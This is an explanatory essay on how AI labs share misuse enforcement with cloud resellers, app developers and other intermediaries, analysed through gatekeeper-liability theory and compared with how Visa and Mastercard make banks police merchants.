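# Delegating misuse enforcement to cloud resellers and other intermediaries in the AI model supply chain

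## How access to a model passes from the lab to the user

The companies that train large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called labs in this section, and each publishes a usage policy that sets rules on what people may do with its models. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, a software company or a reseller instead of dealing with the lab directly. Part of the work of catching and stopping misuse then falls to that other company, an arrangement called delegated enforcement. Any party between the lab and the person making the request is an intermediary. How well delegation can work depends on what each intermediary knows, which varies with the route a request takes.

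### The routes to a model

The most direct route is the lab's own service. A user opens a chat product such as Anthropic's Claude.ai, or a programmer connects their own software to the lab's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The lab collects payment, runs the model and can monitor the traffic.

A cloud platform is a cloud company's service that sells access to models, usually from several labs. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) and Microsoft Foundry. A business that already rents computing from Amazon can use models on Bedrock through its existing account and pay for them on the same bill. Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud arm) processes requests made on Bedrock and does not share the text of those requests with the lab.

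A customer can also buy access to a model through a cloud company that doesn't process the content. In May 2026 AWS added terms for Claude Platform on AWS. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of changes in companies' terms, the customer gets access through AWS, but Anthropic processes the content outside AWS and applies its own commercial terms. A customer with one Amazon account can therefore buy Claude in two ways, and the choice determines which company processes the text. Some authorised resellers are even further from the traffic. Under a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* written for US government buyers, an agency places its order with the reseller Carahsoft, but the agreement governing the service is between the agency and Anthropic.

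An app developer is a company or person that builds a product on a model and offers it to others, having bought access either from the lab or from a cloud platform. An aggregator gives its customers many labs' models through one account and one interface, with authorisation to do so. A relay has no authorisation: it pools accounts and forwards its customers' requests through them, which hides who those customers are. (Relays also go by the name "transfer stations".)

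These routes can be combined. For example, an app can run on an aggregator that buys access from a cloud platform. Each added company knows its own customers but little about their customers.

### How much goes through the cloud platforms

The best public figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing. In 2025, 47% of the company's sales went through Amazon and Google, and the share so far in 2026 is 48% (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). The share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese account of Reuters reporting on an earlier confidential draft. Anthropic's total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If the 48% holds for those six months,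 the two platforms handled about $7.8 billion of it.

Anthropic counts everything a cloud customer pays as its own revenue and treats the platform's cut, about 16 cents per dollar by Reuters' calculation, as a marketing cost. OpenAI has reportedly told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. The dispute matters little here, because subtracting the cut (roughly $351 million in 2025) from both cloud sales and total sales only lowers the cloud share for that year from 47% to about 43%.

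The bigger problem is that revenue through cloud platforms undercounts intermediaries. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from enterprise customers paying by use. Some of those enterprises buy directly from Anthropic to build products for other people. These purchases count as direct sales, even though the people using the products reach Claude through an intermediary. The share of Claude's business that passes through at least one other company must therefore be above 48%, but these figures don't show how far above. The figures also don't apply to other labs. Google, for example, sells its own models to businesses through a cloud platform it owns.

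Besides selling access to Anthropic's models, Amazon and Google invest in the company, supply its computing and compete with it. The prospectus warns that such dependence could create conflicts of interest. Those conflicts could affect misuse enforcement, because the same two companies police Anthropic's customers.

### One request, followed through the chain

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company pastes a file into a document tool and asks for a summary. The tool runs on Claude, which its developer buys access to through Amazon Bedrock.

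The app developer knows the most about the handler. It has the handler's login, the employer's name and the payment details for the subscription. It receives the text as the handler typed it and can keep a history of all earlier requests from the account. It can also close the account without affecting other users.

The developer's software then adds its own instructions to the text and sends both to AWS under the developer's account. AWS holds the developer's contact address, payment method and record of use, but it doesn't need the handler's name, so a thousand handlers can look like one customer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated checks may examine the text for breaches of AWS's rules or the lab's, with storage and human review only in certain cases. AWS may block a single request if it includes an image that appears to be child sexual abuse material. For other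 suspected violations, the documented steps are to email the account holder with questions and to suspend access if the account holder doesn't answer or the breach is real. Because the suspension applies to the developer's account, all thousand handlers lose access to the tool.

The request then reaches the model, which can decline it. The lab trained the model to do this, and it is the lab's only safeguard that remains in place wherever the model is deployed and whoever is using it.

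Anthropic receives little information about how customers use its models through Bedrock. In an older version of its commercial terms for Bedrock, from January 2025 or before, Anthropic described receiving "usage data" from AWS, such as the volume of a customer's use and notice that someone had submitted harmful content, but not the content itself. AWS's current documentation is consistent with this, stating that AWS does not share any prompts or outputs it retains with the makers of the models. Anthropic may therefore learn that the developer's traffic doubled in a week, or that something in it was flagged as harmful, without learning what the handler wrote or that the handler exists. Anthropic also doesn't collect payment for this use itself. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, according to 龙.

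No one in this chain has the handler's full history. If the same person also uses another Claude product that runs on Google's platform, the first developer and AWS have no record of that use, and Google has no record of what went through Bedrock.

### How the rules travel

The lab's rules reach the user through a series of contracts, each binding the next party in the supply chain, but the lab does not receive the text that the user and the model exchange.

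Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. It explicitly covers customers who get access through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as end users of other companies' products that include Claude. AWS lists Anthropic's models on Bedrock as sold by Anthropic. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, customers accept a lab's licence by using its model, in addition to the AWS Service Terms. A Bedrock customer must therefore follow both sets of rules, and can breach one by doing something the other permits.

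In *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS guide for public-sector customers, two of the company's engineers advise checking the lab's policy before building anything, because labs have different rules on surveillance, predictive policing, biometric identification and similar uses. Some restrictions are absolute, but for others the customer can ask the lab for an exception. The lab can therefore allow a particular police force to use its model for a sensitive task, while AWS holds the traffic that would show whether the force used it only for that task.

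The app developer's own users come next in the chain. In its March terms for Google's platform, Anthropic (2024) made the usage policy part of the contract by reference and kept the right to update it, which lets a lab change its policy without asking every cloud customer to sign again. The same terms required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to hold their own users to the policy, and to cooperate when Anthropic reasonably asked for information. AWS's general customer agreement is stricter. It makes the customer responsible for what its end users do, and requires the customer to suspend a user immediately on learning that the user has caused a violation. A developer on Bedrock can easily be bound both to make reasonable efforts to enforce a lab's policy and to answer for what its users do.

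Further down the supply chain, contracts tend to link to the rules rather than state them. Hyland, a business software company, tells customers in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) that models supplied through Bedrock are subject to the AWS Service Terms and the applicable lab's terms, and gives two web addresses. Eden AI, an aggregator, has its customers agree not to violate the policies of the providers behind it. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* required business customers to inform their users that Anthropic's policies applied. These terms give each company contractual grounds to cut someone off, but they do little to ensure that the end user has read the policy, and they give nobody a new way to detect a breach.

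### What counts as misuse

Misuse, for a lab, is any breach of the usage policy, but breaches differ a great deal in what it takes to see them.

The simplest kind of misuse is a single harmful request, such as an image of child abuse or a plain demand for instructions to build a weapon. Anyone who can read the message can catch it without knowing who sent it or what else the sender has been doing. Context still matters sometimes. AWS's guide points out that a police analyst reviewing threats, or a health service processing notes from a crisis, may submit text that looks just as alarming.

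An attack spread over many sessions and accounts is much harder to spot from any one message. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports, for example, that propaganda offices, state-run media and private companies had used Claude to operate invented news sites and large sets of fake accounts. A single request for a 300-word article on a local election looks like ordinary copywriting. Someone can recognise the offence only by connecting that request to hundreds of others and seeing that one organisation is behind the supposed newspapers. This takes account history, preferably from several intermediaries, and the organisers have a strong incentive to divide their work so that no single company holds enough of that history to detect them.

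Another breach is access by a barred customer, someone the lab has banned or does not serve. (Anthropic has a separate Supported Regions Policy on where its products are available.) The requests may be innocent, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, because the breach depends only on who is asking. Reading the text therefore won't reliably reveal it. Detecting it requires the user's identity, and in the insurance example the app developer was the only company that had the handler's.

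### Four tasks that can be delegated

Enforcement is often discussed as one job, but it divides into four, and different companies can hold them.

Checking identity means establishing who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it wants the model for. Banks call this a know-your-customer check. Detecting means running automated tests on requests, or patterns of requests, and flagging possible misuse. Reviewing means deciding whether a flag is right, for example by distinguishing a police analyst from a person making threats. Punishing ranges from a warning to a permanent ban. Anthropic's policy allows it to warn users and to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

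The tasks depend on each other. AWS may detect a suspicious request but still need the developer to identify the user who sent it. The developer can then suspend that user, or ignore AWS's email and risk its own account. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement for that year's summit, lists what the company would weigh before suspending a customer: the severity of the activity, whether it recurred, how far the customer cooperated, and whether the customer had its own mechanisms to prevent misuse. The last factor in effect delegates enforcement, since it means Amazon judges a developer partly on how it polices its users.

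The table shows which company is in a position to do each task, whether or not it does the task well. The entries for aggregators and relays are partly inferred from how those routes work.

| Route | Who handles the text | Checking identity | Detecting | Reviewing | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own service | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Lab | AWS, as holder of the account | Lab | Lab | Lab; AWS can close the account |
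| Bedrock, for a company's internal use | AWS | AWS checks the company; the company knows its staff | AWS; lab gets usage data only | AWS | AWS suspends the company |
| App built on the lab's API | App developer and lab | App developer checks users; lab checks the developer | Either | Either | App developer removes a user; lab removes the developer |
| App built on Bedrock | App developer and AWS | App developer checks users; AWS checks the developer | Either; lab gets usage data only | Either | App developer removes a user; AWS removes the developer |
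| Aggregator | Aggregator and whoever runs the model | Aggregator | Mainly whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, with the aggregator's help | Aggregator removes a customer; lab or cloud platform removes the aggregator |
| Relay | Relay and whoever runs the model | No one the lab can rely on | Whoever runs the model, from pooled traffic | Whoever runs the model, without the customer's identity | Lab or cloud platform closes accounts in the pool |

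## When the law should make a third party prevent wrongdoing

Each company in the supply chain has contractual grounds to cut off the next, but those contracts don't determine who pays when a customer uses a model to harm a stranger, so a court or legislature has to decide. Legal scholars studied this problem long before language models existed, mostly for accountants, employers and internet providers. Their theory centres on the gatekeeper, a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Gatekeeper liability makes that party legally responsible for wrongdoing it could have prevented.

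### Gatekeepers, bouncers and chaperones

The term "gatekeeper" comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should penalise people who could have stopped misconduct but were not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries. His examples included lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people with no right to work.

An accountant who refuses to sign a company's false accounts is acting as a gatekeeper, and becomes a whistleblower by reporting the company to a regulator. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) distinguishes the two by disclosure, since a gatekeeper can resign and keep the reasons confidential, while a whistleblower tells the authorities or the public. The difference matters in practice for AI models. A cloud platform that closes a fraud ring's account and tells nobody has stopped the abuse of its own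 service, but the ring can open an account with a competitor the same day.

Kraakman also separated gatekeepers by how well they know the client. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) explains that "bouncers" refuse to deal with people who fail some simple test, while "chaperones" have a long and close relationship with a client and can watch and influence its behaviour in subtler ways. AWS is mostly a bouncer when it suspends a developer's account. The developer of the insurance tool could be a chaperone, because it knows the claims handler's employer and past requests. Zittrain doubted that early online services could be chaperones, since they would have had to understand everything passing through their systems and judge whether it was true. Software now reads text far more cheaply than people could in 2006, but a platform with a thousand users behind one account still lacks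 a close relationship with them.

Kraakman would compel gatekeeping only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
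4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Costs to innocent people count too, including the friction that policing creates between a gatekeeper and its honest clients.

### Why the wrongdoer's own liability may not be enough

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a fraud would do $500 of damage, and an app developer could prevent it for $20, while a cloud platform could prevent it for $80. Making either one liable for the damage would give it a reason to prevent the fraud, but making the developer liable would save $60.

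Sometimes the parties will assign responsibility themselves by contract. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) uses the example of a retailer and its delivery driver. If victims can easily identify the driver and the driver can pay for any accident, the employment contract will move responsibility to whichever of the two can prevent accidents more cheaply, and the legal rule is only a default. But if the driver has no money, the retailer can leave liability with the driver, and victims can recover only what the driver has. Contracts also can't be relied on if nobody can find the wrongdoer or if the parties can't realistically bargain.

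For those cases, Lichtman and Posner give two reasons to hold a third party liable. The first, control, is that the third party is well placed to detect or deter the bad act. The second, which they call activity level, applies even if the third party can do nothing more to prevent harm. A retailer that pays for unavoidable accidents will charge more for deliveries and make fewer of them, which is the right result if deliveries are dangerous. Neither reason is sufficient. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but the loss of privacy and the interference with legitimate calls would probably be worse than the crank calls.

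Lichtman and Posner were arguing against the legal immunity of internet service providers for viruses that subscribers create or spread. Virus writers are hard to trace, and some estimates put the damage from prominent attacks in the billions of dollars, far more than an individual can pay. Lichtman and Posner concede that this part of their argument is much weaker for subscribers who carelessly pass a virus on, since they are easy to find and each has done only a small share of the damage.

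AI misuse cases divide the same way. Someone running fake news sites from abroad is like the virus writer. An insurance company whose staff use a document tool for something the usage policy forbids is much closer to the careless subscriber, and it can pay. A lab and a cloud platform also have money and a contract with each other, so they can divide costs without much help from the law. A legal rule matters most for people who have no contract with either, such as someone who loses savings to an AI-written scam.

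### A worthwhile customer that nobody will serve

Some liability rules can make intermediaries too cautious, so that they refuse customers who are worth serving (over-exclusion). This is the standard objection to liability, and courts and legislators have worried for years that liability would lead online platforms to cut back services or close. Spier and Van Loo (2025), however, conclude that the economic case for platform immunity is unsound.

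Suppose an intermediary earns $100 from a customer whose use of a model is worth $1,000 to society, including that $100. If there is a 1% chance that the customer's account will be misused to cause $20,000 of harm, the expected harm is $200, and serving the customer is worth a net $800 to society. But an intermediary that must pay for all the harm will refuse the customer, because its expected cost of $200 exceeds its earnings of $100.

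Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, argued that the problem arises because internet providers "do not capture the full value of the conduct" they police. Lichtman and Posner think this misstates the problem, since no seller captures the full value of what it sells, and a provider facing higher costs can raise its price. In the example, $900 of the benefit goes to someone other than the intermediary. If all of it goes to the customer, the customer will pay another $100 and the sale goes ahead. The intermediary refuses the customer only if the customer's own share is below $100 because most of the benefit goes to other people, as it might with a charity that runs a free translation tool. Lichtman and Posner would keep the liability and subsidise such customers. This could work in principle, but someone would have to decide who deserves the subsidy, and a fraudster can claim to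 be a charity.

Higher prices can also drive away honest customers if the intermediary can't tell them from bad ones and has to charge everyone more, a problem Hamdani developed in a 2003 article called *Gatekeeper Liability*. If one of 100 customers will cause the $20,000 of harm, the cost is $200 per customer, and the intermediary has to raise everyone's fee by $100 to break even. If 50 honest customers leave rather than pay, the same $20,000 falls on the remaining 50, at $400 each, and the fee has to rise by $300. More honest customers then leave, while the customer who came to commit fraud has the most reason to stay.

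A negligence rule changes the intermediary's choice, because it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a check costing $40 per customer would cut the chance of misuse from 1% to 0.6%. The check is worth doing because it prevents $80 of expected harm. An intermediary that runs it owes nothing for misuse that still occurs, so it keeps $60 and serves the customer. If it skips the check, it faces the full $200 of expected liability. A safe harbour, which shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, gives the same result if the condition is running that check.

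| Rule | What the intermediary does | Its expected profit | Net value to society | What a court must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Serves, without the check | $100 | $800 | Nothing |
| Full liability | Refuses; even with the check it would lose $60 | $0 | $0 | Who provided the access, and how much harm followed |
| Negligence | Serves, with the check | $60 | $840 | What the check costs and how much misuse it prevents |
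| Safe harbour | Serves, with the check | $60 | $840 | Whether the intermediary ran the check |

The result for full liability depends on how good the check is. If a $40 check instead cut the chance of misuse to 0.2%, a fully liable intermediary would expect to pay $40 in damages and keep $20, so it would serve the customer. Over-exclusion is therefore partly due to poor detection, and the case against strict liability (liability without any need to show fault) weakens as detection improves.

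Negligence is hard for judges to apply. They have to estimate, after something has gone wrong, how much misuse a particular check would have prevented. If they also treat refusing the customer as a possible precaution, they need to know what the customer's use was worth to everyone else. Judges will sometimes get this wrong, and that affects what intermediaries do. An intermediary that runs the check still lets through $120 of expected harm. If it expects a court to wrongly find it negligent in half of the cases where harm occurs, its expected profit falls to zero. If it expects a higher error rate, it refuses the customer, as it would under full liability.

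Under a safe harbour, whoever writes the conditions has to make the hard estimates in advance, instead of a judge making them later. Intermediaries will do no more than the conditions require, even if that is a $5 check that catches nobody, and they will turn customers away if meeting the conditions costs $120 per customer.

US internet law already has both an immunity and a safe harbour. Lichtman and Posner explain that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what others post without requiring particular precautions, while much of the protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act depends on removing suspected infringements quickly. The copyright law also protects a service that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A service can therefore face liability for leaving material up but runs little risk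 by taking it down, which encourages it to remove too much. A safe harbour for AI intermediaries would have the same defect unless wrongful suspensions also had consequences for them.

John Coffee, a scholar of securities law, proposed a compromise for gatekeepers in the financial markets. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes it as strict liability with a cap, set at a multiple of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the wrongdoing client. The cap works poorly with these numbers. If the $100 is a year's revenue and the cap is ten times that, expected liability is only $10 and the intermediary keeps the customer. But it won't run the $40 check, which would now save it only $4. The check saves more than it costs only if the cap exceeds $10,000, and at that level the intermediary loses money on the customer with or without the check.

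### When looking for misuse creates a liability

Strict liability can also discourage monitoring directly. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) reviews Jennifer Arlen's work on companies whose employees break the law. Monitoring helps such a company prevent offences, but it also produces evidence that outsiders can use against the company if one happens anyway. When misconduct is hard to detect from outside, a strictly liable company may be better off not monitoring.

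Two American libel cases against online services show how a court can create this incentive by accident. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because the court believed the company had no way to screen what users uploaded. Its rival Prodigy promoted itself as a family service and screened its message boards. In 1995 a New York court therefore treated Prodigy as a publisher, which made it more responsible for an alleged libel of an investment bank. Zittrain notes that the court acknowledged Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid future liability. Congress overrode the decision in 1996 with section 230.

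*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) favours a mixed rule: high penalties, with reductions for firms that carry out compliance duties. A firm that does everything required would still pay something when an offence occurs, so it would have a reason to take preventive steps that no court has specified. For a cloud platform, this might mean a modest payment for harm that gets past good monitoring and a much larger one for harm the platform missed because it failed to monitor. If the modest payment is set too high, platforms would again exclude too many customers.

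The law also has to deal with intermediaries that arrange not to know about wrongdoing. Lichtman and Posner argue that courts should be sceptical of any "self-imposed inability to detect or deter" it. They criticise taxi businesses that make each cab a separate company to limit what victims can recover. Zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering a request, is a harder case. It leaves the provider with less to review later, and an intermediary could offer it for that reason, but a hospital has a good reason to want it. An automated check can still run on each request before the text is discarded, so a sensible rule could require that check and excuse the provider from spotting patterns that only stored text would reveal.

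Gatekeepers may resist even a well-designed penalty. Cunningham points out that auditors have long resisted any duty to look for fraud in the accounts they examine, partly because a gatekeeper that shows it can do a job may become liable for failing at it. Cunningham suggests rewarding effective gatekeepers as well as threatening them with penalties.

### Firms that regulators draft as enforcers

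Kraakman's lawyers and accountants are paid by the people they watch, which weakens them as gatekeepers. Shapira and Eckstein (2023), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, find the same problem among the outside advisers that companies hire to design and test their compliance programmes. The managers who choose an adviser may not want one who stops the company from profiting by skirting the rules, and advisers rarely face a lawsuit when a programme fails. Shapira and Eckstein want regulators to give companies credit for relying on such experts only if the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least public scrutiny. Delegated enforcement raises the same issue. If a lab can defend itself by pointing to its cloud platform's monitoring, the platform should be accountable for monitoring badly.

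American regulators have meanwhile turned to stronger enforcers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how they require large companies to police the businesses they deal with: Facebook has to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, BP has to audit the operators of offshore platforms, and American Express has to watch its debt collectors for deceptive practices. An app developer can't replace Facebook as easily as a company can replace an auditor that refuses to sign. Because these "enforcer-firms" are usually the client or an essential business partner of those they police, ending the relationship can be a devastating penalty.

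A cloud platform has some of the auditor's weakness, because it earns money from every customer it might suspend. But it also has some of Facebook's power. A developer that has built its product and billing around Bedrock can't leave quickly, and may take a warning from AWS very seriously. This power is greatest over established businesses, which are not the customers most likely to be running a scam.

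Van Loo doesn't endorse this enforcement model, which had too little research behind it in 2020 to support firm conclusions. Van Loo also warns that a badly designed version would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Private enforcement is less transparent than a regulator's rulemaking and involves the public less. A developer that loses access because of a mistaken flag could lose its whole business without a hearing.

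### Kraakman's conditions in the model supply chain

Penalties on the wrongdoer are clearly inadequate for some kinds of misuse. A state propaganda office abroad has little to fear from an American court, and an anonymous fraudster may be impossible to find. But penalties can work against much ordinary misuse. If a registered company with a known address and a credit record uses a model for a purpose the policy restricts, the lab or platform can suspend it and an injured person can sue it. Kraakman's case for compulsory gatekeeping therefore covers serious misuse by people beyond the law's reach, but not everything a usage policy restricts.

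Intermediaries have private incentives to prevent misuse, but these are weaker than the harm would justify. AWS already runs automated checks and suspends accounts, and platforms want to avoid the bad publicity of being linked to a crime. Yet an intermediary with no liability earns the same $100 from a customer with a 10% chance of misuse as from one with a 1% chance. At 10%, the expected harm is $2,000, twice what the customer's use is worth, so the intermediary should refuse. Making existing checks compulsory would at least have precedent, since Zittrain found that early American internet law intervened only where intermediaries were already filtering. But relays hide their customers as part of the service they sell, so new duties would have to fall on the authorised companies whose accounts they use.

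Whether misuse can be detected at a reasonable cost depends on the kind of misuse. Checking single messages automatically is cheap. Tracing a coordinated campaign takes human reviewers, possibly at several companies, and keeping out barred customers requires identity checks on every honest customer too. Enforcement can also harm bystanders, such as the 999 claims handlers who lose the insurance tool because of one bad user. Their loss should count as much as the reviewers' wages. Requiring the app developer to remove only that user would do less damage, provided the developer is honest.

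That leaves Kraakman's requirement that the gatekeeper stop misconduct whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has, and the supply chain comes closest to failing here.

### Wrongdoers who go elsewhere

Kraakman wrote in 1998 that the value of gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". A banned Bedrock customer can try Google's platform, an aggregator, an app with a careless developer or a relay. Applying the same duty to every authorised seller would address the problem of laxer platforms, much as card networks hold every merchant's bank to common rules. The duty would not reach a relay in a country that ignores it, or a downloadable model, which anyone can copy and run on their own machine.

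Downloadable models are the harder problem because there is no gatekeeper who can see the prompts or close an account. Zittrain described a similar change in file sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a maker of file-sharing software, in 2005, but the decision had no practical effect on how that kind of software was distributed or used, and the newest systems no longer had a central service for a court to shut down. Zittrain expected attention to move to the software's developers, with demands that they write programs they could recall or modify after release. A lab that publishes a model is in the same position as those developers, except that it has no dependable way to recall the copies, so its main control over misuse is the decision to publish. Companies that host the files or rent out the hardware to run them could still refuse service, though they may know very little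 about what the user is doing.

A gatekeeper can be worth having even if some of the people it stops do the same damage elsewhere. In the earlier example, the $40 check prevented $80 of expected harm. If half of the people it stopped went on to do the same damage elsewhere, it would prevent only $40 of harm and break even. It would still be worth running if fewer than half succeeded elsewhere, or if all of them switched to a model so much worse that they did less than half the damage. Relays charge money and can disappear with it, and running a large downloadable model takes skill and expensive hardware, so a careless or impatient fraudster may give up, though a state agency probably won't.

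This reply is strongest for capabilities that only the best hosted models have. Blocking a dangerous use of such a model delays that use until a downloadable model can do the same thing, which may be a few months. Weaker models already write fake product reviews and routine phishing emails well enough, so a strict cloud platform mostly moves that work elsewhere.

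## How card networks make banks police merchants

Visa and Mastercard have delegated enforcement to other companies for decades. They license banks, which sign up shops (sometimes through another company), and they hold the banks responsible for what the shops do. The networks have no direct contract with most of the shops that take their cards. Researchers and regulators have shown where this arrangement works and where it fails.

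### How a payment goes out and a dispute comes back

Suppose someone buys $40 of software from a website, using a card from an issuing bank. The website takes cards through an acquirer, the bank that connects a merchant to a card network and is responsible to the network for that merchant. The website sends the card details to its acquirer, the network carries the payment request to the issuing bank, and the issuing bank approves it. The money then moves back along the same route, and the acquirer pays the website after taking its fees.

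Many small merchants never deal with an acquirer. Instead, they sign up with a payment facilitator, a company that registers with the networks under an acquirer's sponsorship and runs its clients' sales through its own account. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed in September against the payment processor Nuvei, explains that the facilitator usually collects the money for all its clients and then pays each of them. Network rules forbid one facilitator from being the client of another, so the chain can't keep growing.

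If the buyer thinks the sale was fraudulent, they can ask the issuing bank to reverse it, which is called a chargeback. When the dispute succeeds, the acquirer has to refund the money and try to recover it from the merchant. If there is a facilitator in between, the acquirer bills the facilitator and the facilitator bills the merchant. If the merchant has emptied its bank account and vanished, the facilitator or the acquirer bears the loss however carefully it checked the merchant beforehand, which makes it strictly liable, but only for the price of the sale.

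Acquirers protect themselves by charging risky merchants more or by keeping a reserve, a share of the merchant's sales held back to cover later refunds. If a merchant sells $100,000 a month and the acquirer holds back 10% for six months, the reserve reaches $60,000, enough to refund 1,500 sales of $40. The acquirer can also close the merchant's account.

Before any of this starts, the networks require an acquirer to find out who owns the merchant, where it operates, what it sells and how it markets it. The acquirer then assigns the merchant a four-digit category code. Telephone sales have their own code, 5966, which brings closer monitoring. The merchant must also be located where the acquirer has permission to operate.

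### Visa's ratio

Chargebacks give individual buyers their money back. The networks also count them, to find bad merchants and the acquirers that tolerate them. In 2025 Visa merged its separate fraud and dispute programmes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Visa (2025) defines the programme's central measure, which covers sales made without the card present, such as online purchases:

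VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

Issuing banks file the fraud reports. A single sale reported as fraud can count twice against a merchant because, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions, Visa began counting fraud-related disputes in May 2025 as well as the fraud reports on the same payments. A sale can also count against a merchant that loses no money on it. Berryman (2026) explains in *The fraud report is a third ledger* that if the issuing bank has confirmed the buyer's identity through Visa's extra authentication step, the bank bears the loss and can't raise a fraud dispute, but it must still report the fraud.

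These thresholds have applied since April 2026:

| Who is measured | Ratio | Minimum fraud reports and disputes in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to under 0.7% | 1,500 in most regions |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | 1,500 in most regions |
| Merchant, "excessive", in the US, Canada, the EU, Asia-Pacific and Latin America | 1.5% or more | 1,500 |
| Merchant, "excessive", in Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 2.2% or more | 150, worth at least $75,000 |

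The merchant thresholds apply only while the acquirer's own ratio is below 0.5%. For each fraud report or dispute, the fee is $4 for an "above standard" acquirer and $8 for an "excessive" merchant, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a guide from the processor Checkout.com. Visa charges the acquirer, which may pass the fee on to the merchants responsible, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

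For example, an American software shop might settle 200,000 online sales in a month. Banks report 1,400 of them as fraud, and buyers dispute 1,900. The ratio is 3,300 divided by 200,000, or 1.65%, so the shop counts as excessive. It would have passed under the 2.2% limit that applied before April. At $8 for each report or dispute, the fee is $26,400 a month once any grace period has run out. If the average sale is $40, the shop takes in $8 million a month, and the fee is about a third of 1% of that, which a profitable scam can afford.

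The acquirer has more to lose. Suppose it settles 10 million sales a month and receives 45,000 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 0.45%. Two shops like this one would raise the ratio to just under 0.5%, and a third would raise it to about 0.52%. The acquirer would then have 54,900 reports and disputes and, at $4 each, could owe up to about $220,000 a month. It can therefore take on two bad merchants of this size but has good reason to refuse a third.

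A merchant can lower its ratio without becoming more honest, because Visa doesn't count disputes that the merchant settles through approved pre-dispute services. If the shop refunds 500 of the 1,900 buyers who complained that way, its ratio drops to 1.4% and Visa no longer classes it as excessive. Those 500 buyers get their money back, but the ones who never complained still don't.

The minimum count creates another gap, for smaller merchants with high fraud and dispute rates. A merchant with 10,000 sales and 1,000 fraud reports and disputes has a ratio of 10%, but in most of the world it falls below the merchant threshold. Its sales still count toward its acquirer's ratio, but they barely change that ratio if the acquirer has a large portfolio. Mastercard's thresholds cover smaller merchants. Its excessive-chargeback category starts at 100 chargebacks in a month and a rate of 1.5%, and a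 higher tier starts at 300 chargebacks and 3%, according to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*.

Visa also watches for enumeration, in which criminals run guessed card numbers through a merchant's checkout to find ones that work. Acquirers have to keep each merchant below 300,000 such attempts a month, or below 20% of its payment requests. The merchant may be innocent, and the pattern shows up in declined payments that no cardholder would notice.

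### Sales that no buyer disputes

Visa's ratio depends mostly on complaints from victims to detect misuse. Someone who orders prescription drugs from an illegal pharmacy and receives them has no reason to call the bank, so the ratio will miss the sale.

Mastercard's Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation programme (BRAM) and Visa's equivalent, the Integrity Risk Program, cover illegal drug sales, counterfeit goods, disguised gambling, child exploitation and prohibited adult content, among other things, according to the FTC. The networks fine the acquirer, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant, and the merchant can lose its account. The networks can act without waiting for a merchant to cross a threshold. In the Nuvei case, Visa acted on a single test purchase by Microsoft.

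Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets penalties for acquirers under BRAM and allows reductions. Acquirers in Mastercard's Merchant Monitoring Program have separate eligibility rules for these reductions. This combination of penalties and reductions is close to Arlen and Kraakman's mixed rule.

Since July 2026, according to Corepay's *Mastercard’s New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*, Mastercard has required acquirers and payment facilitators to investigate a suspected scam merchant within 72 hours and to immediately stop a confirmed one from taking Mastercard payments. The processor Solidgate says an investigation can be triggered by an alert from an outside monitoring service, or by a combined refund and chargeback rate above 5% for a new merchant with at least 500 purchases in 30 days. Counting refunds makes it harder for a scam merchant to stay under the limit by refunding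 customers before they file chargebacks.

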